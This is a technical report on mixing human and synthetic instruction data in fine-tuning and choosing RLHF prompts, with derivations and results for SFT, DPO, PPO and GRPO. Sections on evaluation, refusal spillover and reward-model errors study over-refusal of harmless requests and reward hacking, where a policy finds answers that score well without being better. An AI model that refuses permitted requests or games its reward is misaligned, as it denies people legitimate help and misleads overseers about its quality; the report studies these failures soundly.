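# Mixing human and synthetic instruction data in fine-tuning, and choosing prompts for RLHF

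## How instruction data and training prompts are used

During pretraining, developers adjust a language model's parameters so that it gives high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably do what a person asks. It may respond to a question with more questions, because documents that contain one question often contain several.

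Developers usually turn such a model into an assistant by training it further in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given responses to users' requests, called instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, and training pushes it towards answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly.

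For SFT, developers can use examples written by people, examples generated by a model, or a mix of the two. The mixing ratio is the share of the training set that comes from one source. RLHF doesn't require answers written in advance, but developers still choose the prompts the model responds to during training. Both choices affect how helpful the assistant becomes and how it treats requests it should refuse.

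### Supervised fine-tuning

Training takes an instruction and its response, reads off the probability that the model gave to each token of the response in light of everything before it, and changes the parameters to raise those probabilities. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|}\log P\left(r_{i,j}\mid I_i,\, r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|}$$

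Here $I_i$ is the $i$-th instruction, $R_i$ is its response, $|R_i|$ is the number of tokens in that response, and $r_{i,j}$ is its $j$-th token. A token to which the model assigned probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one to which it assigned probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The sum covers only the response, and the instruction serves as context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches this practice, on the grounds that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. But it may not be optimal. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on three datasets with 35 different weightings of prompt and response tokens. The usual weighting (zero for the prompt, full weight for the response) never gave the best average over five benchmarks, and the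 best weighting beat it by 6.55% on average. That figure overstates the advantage of the alternatives, because the experimenters picked the best of the 35 weightings on the same benchmarks they reported. The gain was also below 5% for nine of the fifteen model-dataset pairs. Response-only loss is therefore a reasonable default, though another weighting would probably do better in some settings.

The fine-tuning loss is averaged over tokens, so a source whose responses are three times as long has three times the weight per example. A mixture that is half human and half synthetic by number of examples can therefore be weighted quite heavily toward the source with longer responses.

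### Who writes the instruction and who writes the response

People or models can write either side of an example, which makes four combinations, and public datasets exist for all of them.

In a human-written example, people write both the instruction and the response. Databricks, a data-software company, had thousands of its employees write the more than 15,000 records in its Dolly dataset, according to VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open instruction-following LLM for commercial use*. The OpenAssistant project relied on volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project had more than 13,500 contributors and produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages.

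Logs of real chatbot use yield hybrid examples, in which a person wrote the instruction and a model wrote the response. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is a collection of one million such conversations, held with 25 models between April and August 2023. The users were visitors to a demo of the Vicuna chatbot and to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), they came to probe and compare the models, and tended to open with adversarial and explicit prompts. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took the first message of each conversation without a toxicity flag, which gave them 732,392 instructions, or 453,889 after they removed duplicates. They then replaced the logged answers with new ones from newer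 models, which is the other common way to make hybrid data.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the million conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. A larger release extends to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic late in that period. It used only the conversations before September 2024 to avoid most of what looked like non-conversational activity. Some of the "human" instructions in such logs may therefore come from scripts.

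In a synthetic example, a model writes both the prompt and the response. Alpaca is an early collection of such examples. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) reports that Alpaca combines new queries generated by the Self-Instruct method, explained below, with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Ma and colleagues count 52,002 examples in Alpaca. Magpie, from 2024, is a much larger collection. When one model's responses are used to train another, the first is called the teacher model and the second the student.

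In the remaining combination, a model writes an instruction to fit a text that a person wrote for another purpose, and that text serves as the response. *LongForm* (2023) uses this method under the name "reverse instructions". In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) have a lightly fine-tuned model write an instruction for each of many web documents and select the best of the resulting pairs, then train a stronger model on those pairs. The method trains models to imitate human prose without requiring people to write responses specifically for training.

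### How developers generate synthetic examples

Self-Instruct needs a small number of human examples to start. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) and their labmates wrote a pool of 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one worked instance. The procedure then used GPT-3, a model that had only been pretrained.

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six from the human tasks and two from those that the model has already generated, and show them to the model so that it continues the list with new instructions.
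2. Ask the model whether each new instruction is a classification task, with 12 classification and 19 other instructions from the seed tasks as examples.
3. Generate instances. For ordinary tasks the model writes an input first and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the possible labels first and then an input for each label, because the other order produced lopsided data: asked for a grammar-checking example, the model usually wrote a grammatical sentence.
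4. Filter. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity (a measure of shared word sequences) to every instruction already there is below 0.7. Simple rules drop instructions that mention images or graphs, instances whose output repeats the input, and inputs that appear with two different outputs.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable, and everything was in order in only 54% of cases. Fine-tuning on this data nevertheless raised GPT-3 from 6.8 to 39.9 ROUGE-L on 119 unseen language tasks, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model fine-tuned using human demonstrations. Much of that gain probably came from learning the format of an answer. The untuned model tended to write repetitive text and failed to stop when it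 should, and a model can learn when to stop even from wrong answers in the right format. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-3 scored 49.5 after training on a human-made collection of language tasks and 51.6 when they added the synthetic data, though the second model was also trained on more data in total.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates instructions without seeds. A chat model reads conversations in a fixed format: a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, and markers that close that turn and open the assistant's. *Magpie* gave Llama-3-Instruct only the first marker. The model had been fine-tuned on many user requests in that position, so it wrote one and then stopped. The same model then received that request in the full format and answered it. Repeating these two steps produced 4 million instructions with responses.

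Xu and colleagues report that Magpie works even on models trained with a response-only loss, which is a little surprising because such a loss never rewards a model for predicting what users write. They suggest that models retain some implicit memory of the instructions they were trained on. If so, Magpie's instructions derive from the private data used to train Llama-3-Instruct, and the method relies more on human input than it appears to.

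After generating the Magpie data, Xu and colleagues had the smaller Llama-3 model rate each instruction for quality and difficulty. They also measured the distance from each instruction to its nearest neighbour to remove near-duplicates, and compared a reward model's score for each response with its score for an untuned model's answer. These checks take little effort, but in effect they use models from one family to judge that family's output, and nobody appears to have checked a sample by hand as Wang's team did. Over half of the instructions were requests for information. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful, which is reassuring, but a student model can learn very little from so few harmful requests about how to respond to them. Developers who want that behaviour have to add examples or prompts written for the purpose. This report discusses the results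 of training on Magpie with the experiments that vary instructions and responses separately.

### Preference data, the reward model and the policy

SFT can only train a model to imitate the responses in its data. RLHF instead starts from preference data, where each item has a prompt, two answers and a judgement of which is better. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that the judgement may come from a person, another model, or votes on a public forum.

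The reward model turns these judgements into a score. It is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices: the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of 2 means a preference about 88% of the time. Training then minimises

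$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

over the collected comparisons, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. Only the difference between two answers to the same prompt appears here. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove, one can add any amount to all the scores for a given prompt without changing either the predicted preferences or the best policy. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore need not mean that the first answer is better.

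Next comes the reinforcement learning itself. The model in training is now the policy, $\pi$, and its material is a set $D$ of RL prompts, requests with no answers attached. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from what that copy would have written, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from. Far from it, a policy can find answers that score well and are no better, which is reward hacking. Prompt choice enters the formula through $D$, since the average that training raises is an average over those requests and no others.

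Most early RLHF work pursued this aim with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy answers a batch of RL prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the procedure subtracts the penalty, $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, from the score. A separate value model estimates the policy's expected score, and training makes answers that score above this estimate more likely and those below it less likely. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one round. Where the task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics or programming, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that runs a unit test or compares the answer with a known solution.

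Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without the reward model and without sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best policy for a reward $r$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

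The constant is practically impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Put the difference into the reward-model loss, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

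Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

DPO uses the prompts in its preference data rather than a separate set of RL prompts, and the answers to them are fixed before training starts. PPO can use any request, so developers have more freedom in choosing prompts but can also choose them badly. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues later compared the two on a 13-billion-parameter model with five preference datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Because the gap is small, developers often choose based on cost, and DPO is much cheaper.

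### InstructGPT as an example of the whole pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the size and source of every prompt set used for OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who had to write the first prompts because users of plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their input as instructions. The rest came from customers who tried an early InstructGPT in OpenAI's web interface, where they were notified that their prompts could be used as training data. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal information and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. The training sets were as follows.

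| Prompt set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The labelers' share falls from 89% to 20% to zero. The 89% overstates the variety of their prompts, because OpenAI built several SFT examples from one labeler's instruction by swapping the demonstrations inside it. Responses to customer prompts were also longer, averaging 88 tokens compared with 38 for labelers' prompts, so customer prompts accounted for 11% of the examples in the training and validation sets combined but about 22% of the response tokens.

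A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the reward model trained on far more comparisons than prompts. It predicted the choices of labelers outside its training group 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which leaves little room for a better score. PPO then ran for 256,000 episodes, about eight per prompt. PPO alone made the model worse at some standard language tasks. A KL penalty 100 times the usual size did not restore its performance, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates largely did.

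Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Comparisons with models fine-tuned on public datasets are more informative about the choice of data. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, two public collections that recast existing language-processing datasets as instructions, using about a million examples from each. It then compared every model with OpenAI's SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations without reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won 73.4% of these comparisons, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. In separate head-to-head comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

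The direct comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data, since only InstructGPT had gone through RLHF. The comparisons with the SFT model avoid that problem, and in those the small dataset comfortably beat the two large ones. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to coverage. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in public datasets, made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This explanation is plausible, but the test favoured OpenAI's data, because the test prompts came from the same source as much of the training data and the labelers who judged the answers belonged to the team that had written the demonstrations. In any case, public datasets with human-made content lost to other human-written data, so the fact that people wrote a dataset is little guide to how well it will work.

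### What the common measures score and miss

Most of the experiments on data mixtures use a judge model to measure helpfulness. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and a judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. Its first version reports how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, and its second version compares against a stronger model. Arena-Hard works similarly, using difficult requests from Chatbot Arena users.

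All three give high scores to answers that look good to another language model, so they can miss factual errors that the judge does not catch, and these judges are known to favor longer answers. Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Ma and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 as the MT-Bench judge, while Chatterjee and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B. Small gaps between scores may also be noise. When Ma's group sampled five answers to each question, a single model's average score varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.16, which excludes the larger uncertainty from having only 80 questions and one training run.

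The usual measure of safety is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The result depends heavily on which requests are chosen and who decides what counts as harm. OpenAI's labelers at first marked outputs as "potentially harmful", but the company dropped the label because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violence, and ran automatic toxicity tests. The toxicity results varied greatly with the prompt. The largest InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful (0.196 against 0.233) but higher when asked to be offensive (0.400 against 0.285), presumably because it was better at following instructions.

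The harmful-response rate doesn't detect over-refusal, since a model that declines every request scores perfectly. Ouyang and colleagues warned that training a model to refuse could make it refuse innocuous instructions too, and XSTest is the usual check for this. It contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, along with unsafe counterparts. A model's over-refusal rate is the share of the harmless requests it declines. The prompts are short, single questions, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model behaves in long conversations or tasks with tools.

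Helpfulness scores cannot replace either safety measure. Ivison and colleagues trained a model with DPO on Chatbot Arena's 2024 preference data. Its instruction-following score, which includes AlpacaEval, rose from 44.2 to 50.7, but its safety score, which combines XSTest with a test of toxic text, fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

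## What theory predicts about mixtures and prompts

The objectives of SFT and RLHF are simple enough that we can work out what an ideal model would learn from a given dataset. An ideal model can assign any probability to any response, independently for each instruction, and is trained until the objective can't improve further. Real models meet neither condition, but the ideal case lets us separate the effects of the objective itself from the effects of a limited model or training run.

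### What a model learns from two sources

Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the SFT examples is human-written and the rest is synthetic. For an instruction $x$, let $h(x)$ and $s(x)$ be its frequency among the human and the synthetic instructions, and let $H(y\mid x)$ and $S(y\mid x)$ be the probability that each source answers it with response $y$. Up to a constant factor, the part of the loss that concerns $x$ is

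$$-\sum_y \Big[\lambda h(x)H(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)s(x)S(y\mid x)\Big]\log P(y\mid x).$$

The model's probabilities must sum to one, so any increase for one response has to come out of the others. At the minimum, a small increase must therefore bring the same benefit for every response. The benefit for $y$ is its bracket divided by $P(y\mid x)$, and this ratio is equal across responses only if $P(y\mid x)$ is proportional to the bracket. *Why think step by step?* (2023), a paper on a different subject, has the formal proof in its appendix. The ideal model is a weighted blend of the two sources:

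$$P^*(y\mid x)=w(x)\,H(y\mid x)+\big(1-w(x)\big)\,S(y\mid x),\qquad w(x)=\frac{\lambda h(x)}{\lambda h(x)+(1-\lambda)s(x)}.$$

The weight $w(x)$ depends on the instruction as well as the mixing ratio. If a request is three times as common in the human set as in the synthetic one, the ideal model answers it in the human way 75% of the time with a half-and-half mixture, and 25% of the time with only 10% human examples. If a request appears only in the human set, $w(x)=1$ whatever the ratio, so cutting the human share from 50% to 5% would not change how the ideal model answers it. The mixing ratio therefore matters most where both sources cover the same requests.

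The ideal model also alternates between the two styles in a blend instead of writing in a style halfway between them. If synthetic responses to a request open with "Certainly" 80% of the time, human responses do so 5% of the time, and the two have equal weight, the model opens with "Certainly" 42.5% of the time. When it does, the synthetic source accounts for 94% of the probability of what comes next (0.80 out of 0.85), so the rest of the answer will nearly always read like a synthetic one.

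On any single request, therefore, a mixture can't beat the better of its two sources. If human responses to a request score 6 on average and synthetic ones 8, the blend scores $6w+8(1-w)$, which is highest when $w$ is zero. An ideal model gains from mixing only if each source is better on some requests, or covers some that the other lacks. If a mixture beats both of its sources in an experiment on requests that both cover, the gain must come from something outside this argument, such as a real model applying what it learned from one request to another.

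Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, turned the blend result into a method for choosing mixtures. They trained a small model on each source, searched for the blend of the small models' predictions that best fitted a target dataset, and used those weights to mix the data for a larger model. With a 410-million-parameter language model, this improved the loss on four targets by 1 to 5%. The weights worked well even though the small models were far from ideal and blending their predictions was, in some cases, much worse than training a new model on the mixture. However, the language experiments were on pretraining text. The theorem behind the method requires every source to have the same distribution of inputs. Pretraining text meets this condition trivially because it has no separate instructions, but human and synthetic instruction sets usually don't meet it.

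### Examples, tokens and the length of responses

For example, a mixture of 9,000 synthetic responses of 400 tokens each and 1,000 human responses of 100 tokens each would contain 3.6 million synthetic tokens and 100,000 human tokens. Human text would make up 10% of the examples but only 2.7% of the tokens. A developer would have to use every human example four times to raise the human share to 10% of the tokens.

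If both sources cover the same requests equally often, the ideal model answers in the human way 10% of the time, which is the human share of examples, even though the human share of tokens is only 2.7%. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each response enters the loss once, as a whole, however long it is. Dividing the total loss by the number of tokens in the dataset rescales every response equally, so it doesn't change the mix that the ideal model learns.

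Token share matters because training has a limited number of updates. Most of the terms in each update come from the long synthetic responses, so the model will probably spend most of its updates learning their vocabulary, layout and reasoning habits. For behaviour that depends on the start of a response, the number of examples is likely a better guide than token share, since a 20-token refusal and an 800-token essay each have one first token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier work which found that the first token largely determines whether a model refuses. A few short refusals may therefore have more influence than their token share suggests.

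The effective mixture also depends on how the developer averages the loss. If the developer averages it within each response and then across responses, each response is weighted in inverse proportion to its length. In the example above, the human responses then have a total weight of 1,000/100 = 10 and the synthetic responses 9,000/400 = 22.5, which makes the ideal model 31% human. The same dataset can therefore count as 2.7%, 10% or 31% human, so a published mixing ratio is hard to interpret without the response lengths and the averaging rule.

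### The best policy for each RL prompt

RLHF has no responses to blend, but its objective has an exact solution too, the one from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. For one prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $r=\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$. That gives

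$$J(x)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}.$$

Let $Z(x)$ be the sum of the denominator over all answers, and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(x)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that this result also holds when the reward comes from a verifier, although algorithms such as PPO only approximate this objective.

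Suppose the SFT model gives a good answer to a prompt 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The best policy gives the good answer 65% of the time with $\beta=0.5$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. But if the SFT model gives the good answer only once in a million tries, the same two settings raise that to only about 7 in a million and 2.2%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as an update of beliefs, with the SFT model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. That prior is the blend the model learned in SFT, so a kind of answer that the SFT data left very rare may stay rare after RLHF even if the reward model scores it highly.

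The full RLHF objective is the average of $J(x)$ over the prompt distribution $D$. A prompt's frequency scales its $J(x)$ but doesn't change where $J(x)$ is maximized. For an ideal policy, doubling the share of coding prompts therefore has no effect, as long as every prompt appears at least sometimes. The objective doesn't constrain the policy on prompts that never appear.

### Why the choice of prompts still matters

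Developers nevertheless put a lot of work into choosing RL prompts. They have reason to, because answers to different prompts depend on the same parameters, training stops well before the optimum, and the reward model is less accurate on some prompts than on others.

Each training step moves the parameters along the gradient of the objective, which is a sum over prompts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[J(x)\right]=\sum_x D(x)\,\nabla_\theta J(x).$$

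The frequency $D(x)$, which dropped out of the optimum, is back. In an ideal model, each prompt would have parameters of its own and the terms would never meet. In a real network they all change the same parameters, so where two prompts pull in opposite directions the more frequent one tends to win, and a step that improves the answer to one prompt changes the answers to others. To a first approximation, a step that makes response $y$ more likely for $x$ also changes its log-probability for another prompt $x'$ by

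$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x')\approx\eta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The product of the two gradients measures how similar the prompts are to the network, which may differ from how similar they are to a person.

Refusals show the effect clearly. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Two of the models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then refused over 90% of harmful requests, but all three also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, which no training example had taught them to do. The estimated similarity between the two kinds of prompt was high throughout training. This estimate used only 25 prompts of each kind, and the experiment was on SFT rather than RLHF. Still, the argument is about gradients, so any method that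 trains by gradient steps should show some spillover of this sort. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same type of analysis to DPO and reinforcement learning.

The prompt distribution also matters when training stops early. InstructGPT's PPO run had about eight episodes per prompt, far too few to reach the optimum for each. Early in training, a prompt that appears twice as often contributes about twice as much to the parameter updates, so the policy ends up closer to the best answers on common prompts. By setting the prompt distribution, a developer with a fixed budget in effect chooses which prompts to improve first.

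#### Errors in the reward model

With a perfect reward model, longer training would at least improve the answers to every prompt. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens with an imperfect one. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

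The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning and $a$ and $b$ are constants to fit. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The whole gain has disappeared by the time $d$ is $e\approx2.7$ times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their peak came later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. The KL penalty, which is supposed to protect against this, had the same effect as stopping early and gave no more gold reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result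 may depend on their settings.

DPO still overoptimizes, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues separate two kinds of error, and both bear on prompt choice. One is plain noise. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the share of any gain in the score that is real is

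$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

On prompts where the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80% of the gain is real, but only 10% is real where the noise has nine times the variance. This noise wastes training, but it can't make the answers worse, so it doesn't explain the fall. The likely cause is the other kind of error, the reward model's unreliability on text unlike its training text. For instance, a reward model trained only on comparisons in which the longer answer was better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

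The formulas describe averages over a broad set of prompts, so applying them to individual prompts is an extrapolation, though it seems a safe one. A reward model trained mainly on writing requests will have had little data on what makes a proof good, so a policy trained on proofs will move into the region where the reward model's scores are least reliable. Experiments that filter prompts by their reward score test the extrapolation more directly.

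Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, responses have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can raise the expected true reward by more than

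$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A larger $K$ helps up to roughly $\log(pM)$. Beyond that, the comparisons contain no more information to use, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the proxy. Because the limit is logarithmic, extra data raises it slowly. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises it by only about 15% when $p$ is close to 1. Aouad and colleagues tested this form with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. It accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

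The fraction $p$ roughly measures how well comparisons made for one prompt inform the answers to another. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.1$, the logarithm is about 11. With $p=0.0001$ it is about 4, which would allow much less optimisation. The model uses the same $p$ for every prompt, and its inventors describe it as stylised. But if $p$ does vary between prompts, a single KL penalty for all prompts will be too strict for requests like those in the preference data and too loose for unusual ones.

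### Prompts that give no signal

A verifier avoids most errors of this kind, but it brings a different problem. Developers often pair it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without PPO's value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage, the number that decides whether training makes it more or less likely, comes from a comparison with the rest of the group. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, give it as

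$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

If the answers are all right or all wrong, every numerator is zero, and the policy learns nothing about the task from the computation used on that group. For a policy that solves a prompt with probability $q$, this happens with probability $q^k+(1-q)^k$.

| Success rate on the prompt | All 8 answers agree | All 32 answers agree |
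|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% |

The same figures apply to success rates of 50%, 20%, 5% and 1%, so very hard prompts are as wasteful as very easy ones. Larger groups help, but in this table they take four times as much compute.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group with mixed results the same total squared advantage, whether one answer out of eight is wrong or four are. Easy prompts therefore contribute less mainly because their groups have mixed results less often. If half the prompts have a success rate of 50% and half a rate of 95%, then with groups of eight, about three-quarters of the groups with mixed results come from the harder half. The effective mixture differs from the one the developer chose, and it shifts during training as the policy learns to solve more of the prompts. Methods that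 select prompts by difficulty as training proceeds are a response to this.

The problem is easy to see in GRPO, but it has a more general cause. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its reward to the power of two-thirds. When the policy's answers to a prompt all earn about the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is very low. They prove a similar result for PPO. In tests with GPT-2 and T5, both small models by later standards, three of seven datasets had many such prompts, and reinforcement learning did little for them.

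SFT doesn't have this weakness, since it supplies the right response and doesn't depend on the model producing it. On some of the datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on just 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward that it reached after SFT on all of them. The SFT mixture therefore also affects which answers RL can reinforce. If it has taught the model to refuse every request that mentions a weapon, all eight answers to a harmless question about a museum's swords will be refusals, and a reward for helpfulness will have nothing to reinforce. A few examples of good answers to such questions in the SFT data could help more than many RL prompts.

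Reward models seldom give two answers exactly the same score, so a group of equally good answers still produces nonzero advantages. The score differences are mostly noise, but dividing them by their small standard deviation makes the advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

### Training on model output over many generations

People who object to synthetic data often cite model collapse, the gradual loss of quality and variety when models learn from the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studied the case in which each generation's output replaces the previous generation's training data. The basic mechanism is sampling. If a model gives some kind of answer 1% of the time and the next model learns from 100 of its answers, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none of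 that kind. In that case, the next model doesn't learn to produce it, and neither do its successors. Rare answers disappear first, and the range of the remaining answers narrows. The researchers saw the same pattern when they repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its predecessor's text. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the model degraded only slightly.

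In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) changed one assumption by adding each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. They worked out the effect exactly for linear regression. When new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulate, the $i$-th generation's output is $1/i$ of the total and adds $1/i^2$ as much error as the first. The sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its initial value however many generations follow. Their experiments with small language models and image models were consistent with this result. The share of real data in the accumulated set falls towards zero while the error remains bounded, so a low human share isn't enough by itself to cause collapse.

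A developer can't use either result to decide how much synthetic data to include in a single round of SFT. Collapse comes from errors that build up over generations, which can't happen in one round. Both analyses also treat the original data as the truth and count any departure from it as error. In SFT, the teacher model is often better at the task than the people who would otherwise write the responses, so a student that departs from the human data may be improving. Developers also usually filter synthetic responses, which adds information that the generating model's raw output lacks.

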